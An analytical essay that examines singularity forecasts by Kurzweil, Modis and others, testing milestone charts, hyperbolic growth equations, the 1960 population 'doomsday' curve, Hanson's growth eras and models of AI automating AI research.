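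Modis thought that any threshold would reflect the judgement of the people choosing it, and considered this a source of bias. For example, he put the start of the world population explosion at about 1950, when there were 2.5 billion people, but noted that some historians put it in the middle of the seventeenth century, when there were about 700 million.

The two dates, 1650 and 1950, rest on different kinds of evidence. By Modis's figures, population grew from 150 million at the time of Christ to 700 million by about 1650, a doubling time of roughly 740 years. It then reached 1.2 billion by 1850, a doubling time of about 260 years. The earlier date therefore marks a change in the growth rate, whereas Modis chose 1950 by judging where a smooth exponential began to look explosive.

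### Human performance as the threshold

For artificial intelligence, the usual threshold is human ability. *The Six Epochs* gives the example of Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, who scorned computer chess in 1992 and lost to a computer in 1997. Kurzweil attributes the defeat to computer power that was doubling every year. On his account, computer power grew at the same rate before and after the defeat, so nobody could have found the date by looking for a bend in the curve.

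This kind of threshold also avoids a problem with measuring intelligence. The computer scientist Toby Walsh points out in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* that whether intelligence grows exponentially depends on the scale we choose, since exponential growth becomes linear on a logarithmic scale. Changing the scale does not change the date on which a machine first beats the best human player.

Walsh's other objection is that human ability is a range. He asks whether a machine would have to pass the average person or the most intelligent person who ever lived. Suppose beating the champion takes a thousand times as much computing power as beating an ordinary club player. If computing power doubled every year, machines would beat the champion about ten years after they beat the club player, and they would pass people at other skills at other times.

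Anyone who claims that we have reached a special moment needs to name a threshold of this sort. In his 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that exponential progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards", but is "one smooth curve". Fortune (2026) quoted him as saying in an interview that we are now in the singularity and "This is the moment." Both statements can be true, but evidence for the second would have to come from what AI systems have become able to do, not from the shape of the curve.

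### When growth really changes pace

Crossing a threshold can change the world without changing the shape of the curve. Water that cools by one degree a minute freezes at 0°C, but the freezing can't be predicted from the earlier temperature readings alone. A reader of Kelly's reposted essay similarly objected that the singularity was always about new forms of organisation rather than rates of change, and that these forms can appear abruptly while the underlying quantity changes smoothly. Kelly agreed that he had conflated the two ideas, and said that such a transition could happen "any day now", long before any singularity.

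A threshold could also change the growth itself. Walsh sees no reason to think human intelligence is a tipping point beyond which machines improve rapidly, though he accepts that some level of intelligence might be. If machines passed such a level and made research faster, the doubling time would fall, and the curve would bend on a logarithmic scale at a date that does not depend on the units.

A linear chart is a poor way to identify a knee. MathBench's *Do ALL curves get "unbent" by taking the log?*, a lesson from the University of Maryland, uses the parabola y = x² as an example. Its values of 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 and 36 seem to take off on a linear scale. But each value is a smaller multiple of the one before (4, 2.25, 1.78, 1.56, then 1.44), so the curve becomes less steep on a logarithmic scale.

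Growth can change pace without any single event causing it. Suppose a country has 1,000 robots of an old type, which double every ten years, and one of a new type, which doubles every year. At first the total grows by about 7 per cent a year, because nearly all the robots are old. The new type catches up after 11.1 years, when there are about 2,150 of each, and then makes up most of the total. On a logarithmic scale, the slope of the total changes fastest at exactly that date, whatever units we use. The curve for the total therefore has a genuine knee (strictly an elbow), although the curve for each type alone does not.

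The double exponential growth that Kurzweil reports for computers still curves upward on a logarithmic scale. That curve is itself exponential, so the place where it seems to bend most depends on the axes, as it did for the robots.

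## Will one generation see more change than all earlier ones together?

One generation can see more change than all earlier ones together even if the growth curve has no bend. In steady exponential growth, each doubling adds as much as everything before it, so the claim is true whenever the doubling time is shorter than a generation. It has then been true for as long as the growth has lasted, so it does not single out people alive today. The claim is also hard to test because there is no agreed unit of change.

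### Kurzweil's 20,000 years

Kurzweil's forecast of 20,000 years of progress in the twenty-first century starts from the premise that the rate of progress doubles every decade. His unit is one year of progress at the pace of 2000. We have to infer the working from his totals, which fit a rate that jumps to twice its 2000 level at the start of the first decade and doubles again at the start of each later one:

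10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years.

The same steps give his figure of a century of progress in the first 25 years, since (10 × 2) + (10 × 4) + (5 × 8) = 100. Halving the rate for each earlier decade gives the twentieth century 10 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + … + 1/512), or about 20 years of progress, which matches his figure in *The Ascendance of Science and Technology*.

If the rate rises smoothly instead of in jumps, the totals are lower but almost as startling. The century brings (10 / ln 2) × (2¹⁰ − 1), or about 14,760 years of progress. The first 25 years bring 67 years of progress, and the first 30 bring 100.

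If the rate of progress doubles smoothly every ten years, all the progress made before 2000 adds up to 10 / ln 2, or 14.4 years of progress at the 2000 rate. That total includes fire, farming, writing and the steam engine, so anyone who finds it too small to believe has a reason to doubt the premise.

The historian Michael Bess draws a more extreme conclusion in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*. He takes Kurzweil to mean that progress equal to the whole twentieth century's will next take 14 years, then 7, and so on. By the fifteenth round, about 27 years from the start, that much progress takes roughly eight hours, which Bess calls absurd. This result comes from halving the time each round. If the rate of progress instead doubles every decade, successive batches of twenty years' progress take 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years, and the fifteenth takes about 11 months.

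### A rule for any generation

Suppose that accumulated change doubles every D years and a generation lasts G years. Over the generation, the total is multiplied by 2^(G/D), so the generation adds

2^(G/D) − 1

times everything that came before it. The table gives the result for a generation of 25 years and for a lifetime of 80.

| Doubling time of accumulated change | Added in 25 years, as a multiple of everything before | Added in 80 years |
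|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 4.7 | 255 |
| 25 years | 1.0 | 8.2 |
| 35 years | 0.6 | 3.9 |
| 100 years | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 1,000 years | 0.02 | 0.06 |

Income per head doubles every 35 years if it grows by 2 per cent a year. Over a 25-year generation it rises by only 0.6 times its starting level, but over an 80-year lifetime it rises by 3.9 times that level. Ordinary economic growth therefore brings one generation a larger rise in income than all earlier ones together only if "generation" means a lifetime rather than the gap between parents and children.

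The formula does not depend on the date, so if the doubling time is constant, either every generation sees more change than all earlier ones together or none does. A generation can be the first to do so only if the doubling time shrinks to less than the length of a generation.

Kurzweil's account of history implies that a generation long ago saw more change than all earlier ones together. He writes that more technological change occurred in the nineteenth century than in the nine centuries before it, which fits a doubling time of up to about 100 years. He also claims that more occurred in the first twenty years of the twentieth century than in the whole of the nineteenth, which requires a doubling time of about 20 years. If both claims are right, the first 25-year generation to see more change than all earlier ones together was alive around 1900.

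### What to count

Even if we agree on what to measure, the answer depends on how we add it up. By Kurzweil's count, computer performance had doubled slightly more than 32 times between the Second World War and 2001, when it was doubling every year. Another 25 years at that pace would add about 34 million times all the performance gained before. But if we count each doubling as one step, on the grounds that people notice ratios rather than amounts, the new generation sees only 25 steps, compared with 32 for the earlier ones.

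Kurzweil also points out that electricity and the telephone took decades to reach a quarter of the American population, whereas the World Wide Web took a few years. This shows how quickly inventions reach people, but not how much they change people's lives. Someone who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s saw the arrival of electric light, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and nuclear weapons. Whether that was more change than the Web brought depends on what matters to the person judging.

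### Counting milestones

Lists of historical turning points seem to offer a unit for measuring change that covers both the plough and the microchip. On Kurzweil's chart of major events, "Countdown to Singularity", the gaps between events shrink from billions of years to decades. Modis (2012) says in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* that a central graph in Kurzweil's book uses data Modis had collected for his own work.

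Modis (2002), in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, gathered 302 dates from thirteen lists. The lists included the astronomer Carl Sagan's "Cosmic Calendar", timelines from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the American Museum of Natural History, and a list by the Nobel laureate Paul Boyer. Modis sorted the dates into periods that became longer further back in time, and identified 28 clusters. The first was the Big Bang, and the last, which he dated to 1995, was the Internet and the sequencing of the human genome.

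To turn dates into amounts of change, he assumed that

importance = change × time until the next milestone.

If all the milestones are equally important, the change each one brings is inversely proportional to the time until the next. By his dates, 123 years passed between the industrial revolution and modern physics, and 50 between modern physics and the cluster of DNA, the transistor and nuclear energy. Modern physics therefore counts as about 2.5 times as much change as the industrial revolution (123/50).

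The formula makes the result depend on how finely people divide history. Modis's "modern physics" milestone includes radio, electricity, the car and the aeroplane. If he had counted these as four equally spaced milestones, the wait for each would have been 12.5 years, and each would have brought four times as much change as the single milestone did. His sorting method also favours acceleration. If the periods get longer towards the past and each contributes one milestone, the milestones will almost automatically be further apart in the distant past.

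The record is thinnest for the most recent period. The museum's list ends with Columbus, and only Sagan's list and Modis's own cover the twentieth century. Modis acknowledged in 2012 that he had supplied the dates for one list himself, that his own list consisted of guesses, and that another source was an assignment a biology professor had posted for a class.

### Why recent events crowd together

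Modis himself raised the most basic objection, that the pattern could arise simply because people know more about recent events than distant ones. A woman had told him that Facebook belonged on the list because it was as important as the Internet, and he wondered whether Thomas Edison would have agreed.

A list of milestones can seem to show acceleration even when there is none. Suppose important events happen at a constant rate, but an event's chance of making the list is inversely proportional to its age. The period from 1,000 to 2,000 years ago contains a hundred times as many events as the period from 10 to 20 years ago, but each is a hundredth as likely to be listed. Both periods therefore contribute the same number of milestones, as does the period from 1 billion to 2 billion years ago. The milestones are then evenly spaced on a logarithmic time axis. Modis's list looks much like this,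 with each milestone on average 2.2 times as old as the next.

Forgetting cannot explain all acceleration. World population, for example, began to double faster after 1650, and population estimates do not depend on which events people find memorable. But we cannot tell from a list of milestones how much of their clustering near the present reflects faster change.

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier asked whether Kurzweil was choosing points to fit the curves he wanted. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, Kurzweil replied that adding more points made his exponential trends clearer, and asked whether Lanier thought a calculating device from about 1901 offered better value than those of 2001. This is a good defence of his computer graphs, because anyone can look up another machine and check its speed and price. It does not help the milestone chart, because adding a milestone shortens the gap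 between milestones, which is what the chart measures.

In a reply printed with Modis's *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Kurzweil similarly limited his thesis to the capacity and price-performance of information technologies, and wrote that national income and population were irrelevant to it. That limit makes the thesis easier to test, but a trend in computing cannot by itself show that life as a whole will change more in one generation than in all earlier history.

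The chart's time axis also always leads to the present, a flaw that underlies Drum's extension of the chart in Washington Monthly's *the singularity* (2005). Kelly claims in *The Technium* that Benjamin Franklin could have drawn a similar chart in 1800, and we can test that claim with Modis's dates.

The milestones form a rising straight line on such a chart if the time from each one to the next is a roughly constant fraction of how long ago it occurred. The table shows that fraction for observers in 1800 and 2000.

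| Milestone | Years until the next | Wait as a fraction of age, seen from 1800 | Seen from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First cities | 6,093 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Wheel, writing | 2,470 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Democracy, city states | 997 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Zero and decimals | 901 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| Renaissance | 316 | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| Industrial revolution | 123 | – | 0.55 |
| Modern physics | 50 | – | 0.50 |
| DNA, transistor, nuclear energy | 45 | – | 0.90 |

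The fraction is usually about half, and in both columns it is highest for the last complete interval. An observer in 1800 with the same list would have seen milestones crowding towards 1800 in much the same way. A list actually written in 1800 would probably have shown even more crowding, because it would have included eighteenth-century events that later authors left out.

### The milestones that did not come

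Modis fitted two curves to his 28 milestones. In the exponential one, each milestone brings 2.13 times as much change as the one before, so the wait between milestones shrinks by that factor each time. These shrinking waits add up to a finite period, so growth measured by the calendar is hyperbolic, meaning that it reaches infinity at a definite date. Modis calculated that people still alive in 2026 would have witnessed "all the change that can ever take place".

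He preferred a logistic curve, on which change per milestone peaked around 1990. He reported a confidence level of 70 per cent for this fit and 30 per cent for the exponential. The two curves differ most over the final interval in the data, which runs from the cluster of DNA, the transistor and nuclear energy to the Internet. The exponential predicts an interval of 29 years and the logistic predicts 42. By his dates, it lasted 45. If he had dated the Internet to 1969, when its forerunner Arpanet carried its first message, the interval would have been 19 years and would have favoured faster growth.

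Modis also tried the method on thirteen transitions chosen by another author, Richard Coren, and found that change peaked around 1860. He called this exceptionally good agreement. But a peak in 1860 would mean that the Victorians, rather than the baby boomers, saw the fastest change.

The curves' forecasts were a clearer test than their fits. The exponential curve predicted milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, while the logistic curve predicted none until about 2033. Modis counted no new milestones in his 2020 update, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*. Others might count the smartphone (2007) or the gene-editing method CRISPR (2012). But the exponential curve also predicted a new milestone every six days by 2022, which no reasonable way of counting could produce.

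The failure of that curve does not show that change is slowing. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, also favours a slowdown, treating the calculated date of the singularity as an inflection point after which the pace of global evolution falls. However, Modis (2025) has since changed his count in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, where he treats AI as the latest milestone, comparable in importance to the Internet, and expects the next in 2050–2052.

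Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, dates the AI milestone to 2023, ten years earlier than the logistic forecast. The milestone also includes social media, although in 2012 he cited Facebook as an example of how people overrate recent events. The gap between the Internet and AI was 28 years, the shortest on the list, so the slowdown he expects has not yet appeared in his data.

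We can use the 2026 list to test the claim about generations because it covers only human history, from the domestication of fire onwards. The next table applies his formula to the latest milestones whose waits are complete.

| Milestone | Date | Years until the next | Change (1,000 divided by the wait) | As a multiple of all earlier milestones together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renaissance, printing press | 1513 | 287 | 3.5 | 1.3 |
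| Industrial revolution | 1800 | 103 | 9.7 | 1.6 |
| Modern physics, electricity, cars | 1903 | 46 | 21.7 | 1.4 |
| Nuclear energy, DNA, transistor | 1949 | 46 | 21.7 | 0.6 |
| Internet, genome sequencing | 1995 | 28 | 35.7 | 0.6 |

Someone who lived from 1880 to 1960 saw the milestones of 1903 and 1949, which together brought 2.8 times as much change as everything earlier. Someone who lived from 1945 to 2025 saw those of 1949 and 1995, which together brought 1.5 times as much, and also saw AI arrive. Including AI raises that figure to 2.5 if the next milestone comes in 2050, as Modis expects, or to 5.3 if it comes in 2030. By this measure, both lifetimes saw more change than all earlier history, but we cannot yet rank them because calculating AI's contribution requires the date of the next milestone.

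The Scientific American column *In the Year 9595* questions any forecast that places the biggest event in history within the forecaster's own lifetime, on the principle that we are not special. This is a fair challenge to Modis's view that baby boomers live at the peak of change. It does not apply to the weaker claim that each generation sees more change than all earlier ones combined, because that can be true of many generations in a row.

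### A century in a decade

A newer version of the claim attributes the acceleration to AI that can replace human researchers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that such AI would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. It illustrates this pace by replaying the years since 1925 at ten times the speed, so that about 200 days separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first atomic test, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours.

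Their argument has four main premises:

1. AI research effort grows much faster than human research effort. They estimate that running a model of a given ability becomes ten times more efficient each year and that the hardware for running models grows 2.5-fold, which together allow 25 times as much AI work. Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year.
2. AI will come to match the total research effort of humans. In March 2025, they thought this likely within two decades.
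3. Rapid growth will continue after that point. Even in their conservative scenario, with no larger training runs and no feedback loop of AI improving its own software, AI research effort grows fivefold a year, or about 10 million-fold in a decade.
4. Extra research effort will still produce enough extra progress, although ideas become harder to find and researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work.

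For the last premise, they use a model in which present progress depends on research effort growing by 4 per cent a year. Progress at ten times the speed would need effort to grow by 40 per cent a year, which multiplies it by 29 over a decade. Because some research is duplicated, reaching the higher speed at the outset also takes an immediate 21.5-fold increase in effort. Multiplied together, these increases come to about 620-fold, far less than the 10 million-fold increase in the conservative scenario.

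Unlike Kurzweil's version, this one would single out a particular generation. In the model, productivity normally grows by 1.25 per cent a year, which doubles output from the same labour and equipment every 56 years. A century of that growth multiplies productivity by 3.5. If it all came in one decade, those ten years would add 2.5 times as much productivity as all earlier years combined, compared with 0.13 times in a normal decade. The doubling time would fall to under six years, and a logarithmic chart would show a real breakpoint.

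The main difficulty is that research also needs laboratories, materials and time. A drug trial has to wait for patients to respond, however many AI systems are ready to analyse the results. If a tenth of a typical project's time is waiting that nobody can shorten, even infinitely fast thinking can make the project only ten times faster, which is just enough to fit a century of progress into a decade. If the share is a fifth, the limit is five times.

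MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that physical limits would slow progress, and allow for a further tenfold increase in research effort to compensate. They expect AI to design better experiments, reuse old data and replace some experiments with simulations, while robots later carry out more of the physical work. It is uncertain how much waiting these methods would remove. That amount matters more than the exact growth rate of AI effort, because another thousandfold increase in thinking adds little once unavoidable delays limit the pace of research.

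They also argue that the slowest fields do not set the overall pace, because progress is an average across fields. They say a decade could contain a century of progress even if medicine and high-energy particle physics stood still, as long as fields such as mathematics and computer science advanced far enough. The result then depends on how much weight each field gets, and an average that gives most weight to health could show little progress in the same decade.

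## Which growth models speed up without limit?

Growth speeds up in percentage terms only if its doubling time shrinks. Whether that happens depends on how much the existing level of technology helps to produce more. Economists often describe this with one short equation:

dA/dt = g·A^φ

Here A is the level of technology, dA/dt is the amount added per year, and g is the growth rate at the start, when A = 1. The exponent φ (the Greek letter phi) measures how much existing technology helps produce new technology. If φ = 0, it does not help, and A grows by the same amount every year. If φ = 1, doubling A doubles the yearly gain, so the growth rate stays the same. If φ = 2, doubling A quadruples the yearly gain.

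### Solving the equation

When A starts at 1, the solution is

A = e^(gt) if φ = 1, and

A = (1 + (1 − φ)·g·t)^(1/(1 − φ)) otherwise.

If φ is below 1, the expression in the outer brackets grows by the same amount each year, and A is some power of it. For example, φ = 0.5 gives a parabola. A never stops growing, but each doubling takes longer than the last. If φ is above 1, the same expression shrinks, and because the power is now negative, A rises ever faster. The expression reaches zero, and A becomes infinite, at

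t = 1/((φ − 1)·g).

This is hyperbolic growth, and the date is called a finite-time singularity. The table shows how many years A takes to reach various levels when g is 7 per cent a year.

| Level of A | φ = 0.5 | φ = 1 | φ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.8 | 9.9 | 8.4 |
| 4 | 28.6 | 19.8 | 14.3 |
| 8 | 52.2 | 29.7 | 18.5 |
| 16 | 85.7 | 39.6 | 21.4 |
| 1,024 | 886 | 99 | 27.7 |
| 1,048,576 | 29,229 | 198 | 28.5 |
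| Infinity | Never | Never | 28.6 |

(The middle column has a doubling time of 9.9 years, not the 10.2 of a savings account at 7 per cent, because growth here compounds continuously instead of once a year.)

In the last column, the first doubling takes 8.4 years, the second 5.9 and the third 4.2. Each doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the one before (the exact factor is 2^(1 − φ)). Like the shrinking waits between milestones on Modis's exponential curve, these doubling times add up to a finite total, here 28.6 years.

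If φ is only slightly above 1, A can take a very long time to become infinite. With φ = 1.01 and the same g, it takes 1,429 years. Over the first century, A grows 1,418-fold, compared with 1,097-fold for a pure exponential, and its growth rate rises from 7 per cent to 7.5 per cent. The two curves would be hard to tell apart using a century of noisy data.

### Faster than exponential but never infinite

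In this equation, all growth that is faster than exponential reaches infinity. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that this is a result of using powers of A, and does not hold for growth in general. If the yearly gain is some function f(A), then climbing from A to A + dA takes dA/f(A) years. The whole climb takes

∫ dA/f(A),

added up from the starting level to infinity. The curve reaches infinity at a definite date only if this total is finite.

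Ord's example of growth that fails the test is dA/dt = A·log A. Its solution is A = A₀^(e^t), where A₀ is the starting level. This is a double exponential, because the logarithm of A grows exponentially. If A starts at 2, the next doublings take 0.69, 0.41 and 0.29 units of time, and the nth takes roughly 1/n. A doubling time that shrinks towards zero is therefore not enough to guarantee that growth reaches infinity in finite time, because the sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ and so on has no finite total.

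A small change can turn one kind of growth into the other. If we raise the logarithm in Ord's example to any power above 1, A reaches infinity at a definite date.

In a discussion with Vinge and the robotics researcher Hans Moravec, quoted in Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Kurzweil gave a reason to expect growth of the A·log A kind. He suggested that a network of n people is worth about log n to each of them, so its total value is n·log n. He doubted that anyone could justify a power above 1 on theoretical grounds. He also tentatively ruled out anything faster than a double exponential, because he thought infinite information was very unlikely.

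Moravec's models reach infinity in finite time if computers do the research. He assumed that computer speed, V, rises exponentially with knowledge. If a fixed number of unassisted humans do the research, knowledge grows at a constant rate and V grows exponentially, which is the case φ = 1. If computers do it, knowledge grows at a rate proportional to V, and the equation becomes dV/dt = V², which is φ = 2. Moravec considered the assumed link between knowledge and speed far too optimistic, but he found that several weaker links also led to infinity.

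In a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, money spent on AI adds to the community of computer scientists, and a larger community makes computers cheaper faster. Solomonoff counted from the point when machines have roughly human ability. Growth then becomes infinite in under five years at his highest level of spending, and in about 21 years at a hundredth of that level. Spending changes the date relatively little because the feedback produces most of the growth.

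### Kurzweil's equations

Kurzweil set out his own model in a sidebar to *The Law of Accelerating Returns*. It starts with two quantities, the computing power that a given sum buys (V) and the world's knowledge of how to build computers (W). Power is proportional to knowledge, and the yearly gain in knowledge is proportional to power:

V = c₁·W

dW/dt = c₂·V

Together these give dW/dt = c₁·c₂·W, which is ordinary exponential growth. His data showed a shrinking doubling time, so he added spending on computers, N, which grows exponentially at a rate of its own. Knowledge now grows in proportion to the total amount of computing:

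dW/dt = c₂·N·V = c₁·c₂·e^(at)·W,

where a is the growth rate of spending, and N is 1 at the start. The growth rate of W is c₁·c₂·e^(at), which itself grows exponentially. The solution is a true double exponential:

V = V₀·exp((c₁·c₂/a)·(e^(at) − 1)).

However, the solution that Kurzweil printed is

V = Ca·(Cb^(Cc·t))^(Cd·t).

Raising a power to a power multiplies the exponents, so this formula is a constant raised to a multiple of t², and its growth rate rises by the same amount each year. Kurzweil called it a double exponential, but the growth rate of a double exponential rises by the same factor each year. The label fits his equations but not the solution he printed. Sandberg repeats both the formula and the label.

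The difference matters over long periods. Suppose a growth rate rises from 20 per cent to 40 per cent in 20 years. A century after the start, it will be 120 per cent if it keeps rising by 20 percentage points every 20 years, but 640 per cent if it keeps doubling every 20 years.

Neither version reaches infinity, because spending follows a fixed schedule no matter how good computers become. Sandberg questions this assumption, since better computers could make the economy richer and so increase spending on computers. If spending were proportional to knowledge, the equation would become dW/dt ∝ W², and W would reach infinity. Even if spending grew only as the tenth root of knowledge, φ would be 1.1, and W would still reach infinity.

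### The forecast for 2025

Kurzweil also fitted a formula to twentieth-century machines, and this one is a true double exponential:

calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11).

The formula's doubling time falls from 4.1 years in 1900 to 1.2 years in 2000 and 0.9 years in 2025. For 2025 it gives 5.0 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. Kurzweil estimated a human brain's capacity at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. The formula passes that level late in 2023, in line with his forecast that $1,000 would buy one brain's capacity around that year.

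To compare this with real hardware, we have to decide what counts as a calculation, because chips work faster on less precise numbers. Nvidia rates the B200, one of the leading AI chips of 2025, at about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 9 × 10¹⁵ on 4-bit numbers. AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, and the table is based on an assumed price of $30,000.

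| | Calculations per second per $1,000 | Kurzweil's formula is too high by a factor of | Year in which the formula gives this value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's formula for 2025 | 5.0 × 10¹⁶ | – | 2025 |
| B200, 16-bit numbers | 7.5 × 10¹³ | 670 | 2016 |
| B200, 4-bit numbers | 3.0 × 10¹⁴ | 170 | 2018 |

Kurzweil assumed that calculations after 2000 would be specialised for neural networks and at least 100 times cheaper than conventional ones. AI chips are already built for neural networks, so this saving does not explain the gap. Demand for these chips exceeds supply, and the resulting high prices explain some of the gap, but even at 4-bit precision the price would have to fall to under $200 to close it.

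The forecast was off by only seven to nine years, which is modest for one made in 2001. The error in the shape of the curve is more serious. Kurzweil expected the doubling time to fall from 1.2 years to 0.9, but going from the formula's value for 2000 to the B200 takes 15 to 17 doublings, or one every 1.5 to 1.7 years. Computing per dollar kept growing exponentially, but on this comparison the doubling time became longer after 2000.

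### The population explosion that was due last month

The best-known hyperbolic forecast is of world population. In "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", published in *Science* in 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster, with Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, fitted a hyperbola to population estimates covering about two thousand years. The curve reached infinity on the date in the title. That date has now passed, and the world has a little over 8 billion people.

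The curve has the form N = C/(T − t), where N is population, C is a constant and T is the date at which N becomes infinite. This is the case φ = 2, in which each doubling takes half as long as the one before. In 1975 the astrophysicist Sebastian von Hoerner used the round numbers C = 200 billion and T = 2025. The table compares the dates his version gives for each population level with the actual dates.

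| Population | Date on the hyperbola | Actual date |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1825 | About 1804 |
| 2 billion | 1925 | 1927 |
| 4 billion | 1975 | 1974 |
| 8 billion | 2000 | 2022 |
| 16 billion | 2012 | Not reached |

The first three rows cover the period the curve was fitted to, so only the last two test it as a forecast. Population doubled from 2 to 4 billion in 47 years. The curve predicted that the next doubling would take 25 years, but it took 48. Sandberg says the hyperbola stopped fitting in about 1970, more than half a century before the date when it predicts infinite population.

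The economist Michael Kremer proposed a mechanism for the earlier acceleration in 1993. As Sandberg describes it, the model has two parts:

1. Income per person stays at the level needed for survival, because any surplus feeds a larger population. Better technology therefore means more people rather than richer people.
2. A larger population contains more people who can improve technology, and an invention can benefit everyone. The growth rate of technology is therefore proportional to the number of people.

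Together these make the population's growth rate proportional to its size, so dL/dt ∝ L², where L is the number of people. Kremer tested this against estimates going back a million years and found that larger populations had grown faster.

One objection to Kremer's mechanism is that a large share of inventions came from a few places at particular times, such as ancient Greece, Song China and Renaissance Italy, while huge populations elsewhere contributed little. The mechanism could still hold as an average over thousands of years, but it is a poor guide to any particular century.

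The first part of the mechanism broke down because people had fewer children as incomes rose, so better technology made them richer instead of more numerous. Biological limits would soon have ended the hyperbolic growth anyway. In von Hoerner's version, population should have been growing by 5 per cent a year in 2005 and 10 per cent in 2015, which is more than human reproduction can sustain. The physicist Sergey Kapitza added a limit of this kind to the model, which removed the infinity and gave population growth an inflection point around 2000 instead.

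Technology could have kept accelerating after the population curve failed. The second part of Kremer's model, that more minds produce more ideas, could still be true, but better technology no longer leads to more minds. AI could restore that link if computers can do the work of researchers, because people can build more computers much faster than they can raise children.

### Hanson's eras

The economist Robin Hanson proposed a different account of the long acceleration, in which growth is exponential most of the time and occasionally changes pace. He fitted several models to estimates of world output over the last two million years. According to Sandberg, a sum of four exponentials fit better than a hyperbola, and a blend of three exponentials, with the same number of fitted parameters as the sum, fit better still. The three exponentials correspond to the eras of hunting, farming and industry.

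| Era | Doubling time of world output | Speed-up over the previous era |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | – |
| Farming | 909 years | 246-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144-fold |

Each change of era took less time than one doubling in the era before. On a logarithmic scale, the curve has three nearly straight stretches joined by short bends. These bends are real breakpoints because a new way of producing things took over at each one, as the faster-growing type of robot did in the earlier example.

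The world economy has not yet reached the industrial doubling time of 6.3 years. Doubling that fast means growth of 11.6 per cent a year, whereas the world economy has grown by about 3 to 4 per cent a year in recent decades. The fitted curve is a blend of exponentials, so its growth rate lies between those of the separate eras and approaches the 6.3-year pace only as the newest era comes to dominate.

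Hanson suggested that another era could follow. If each era lasts about the same number of doublings, the next change would come in the twenty-first century. If growth again sped up by a factor of 144 to 246, world output would then double every 9 to 16 days. The evidence for this is thin because there have been only two earlier changes, and the first depends on rough estimates of Stone Age output.

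The model doesn't require a fourth era, and without one, growth settles into an ordinary exponential. But if the eras continued forever, each with the same number of doublings and a hundred times faster than the last, growth would reach infinity at a definite date. This is because each era would be shorter than the last by a constant factor, as the doubling times are when φ is above 1.

Hanson's model makes it hard to tell whether we are at a turning point now. Growth within an era is roughly steady, so the existing trend gives little warning before a new era begins, whereas in a hyperbolic model recent acceleration is a sign of more to come. Sandberg notes that steady growth within eras contradicts the common claim that innovation has been accelerating recently.

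### AI that improves AI

The most closely studied feedback loop today is the use of AI to improve AI software. In 2025 Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson asked whether this loop could lead to an explosion in AI progress without more computer chips, once AI can do all the work of AI researchers.

Suppose a laboratory has enough chips to run 1,000 AI researchers. If they find a way to run the same AI with half the computing power, the laboratory can run 2,000. The next doubling of efficiency will probably be harder, because researchers find the easier ideas first. If it takes 1.5 times as much work as the first, the 2,000 researchers will finish it in three-quarters of the time, and progress speeds up. If it takes three times as much work, they will need 1.5 times as long, and progress slows down.

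*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) states the model as

dA/dt = A^(1 − β)·E^λ,

where A is the quality of the software and E is the amount of research labour. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. The exponent λ measures how much extra labour speeds up research, and is below 1 if researchers who work at the same time duplicate one another's efforts. When AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, E is proportional to A, and the equation becomes

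dA/dt ∝ A^(1 + λ − β).

This is the original equation with φ = 1 + λ − β. Growth speeds up if λ is larger than β, that is, if the ratio r = λ/β, called the returns to research, is above 1. Doubling the total amount of research ever done makes software 2^r times as efficient.

The same paper gives an example in which software efficiency first doubles in 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 0.76 times as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, software is 512 times as efficient and its growth rate has risen more than tenfold. If the series continued forever, efficiency would become infinite at 18.75 months, less than two months after the ninth doubling.

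Eth and Davidson based their estimate of r largely on evidence about past software progress, including work by the research organisation Epoch AI. The method compares how fast software became more efficient with how fast research effort grew. They concluded that r was more likely above 1 than below. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* also says that returns above 1 could lead to hyperbolic growth.

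The data are weak, however. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and language models. The central estimates were above 1 in all three fields, but the uncertainty ranges included values below 1. The paper measured research effort by counting published papers, which misses ideas borrowed from other fields, such as the computer vision work that inspired a technique used in language models.

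They also tried a second method, based on OpenAI's growth since late 2022. They put the continuous growth rates at 1.1 a year for software efficiency, 1.3 for computing and 0.85 for staff. Computing makes up about two-thirds of the research budget, so r comes to

1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96.

A larger problem is that AI researchers need chips to run experiments as well as to think. If the number of chips is fixed, extra researchers have to share the same computing power for experiments. Using a standard model of how labour and computing combine, Ho and Whitfill found that this divides the effective value of r by three, which puts all their estimates below 1. If no amount of thinking can replace experiments, the loop cannot speed up without limit, whatever the value of r.

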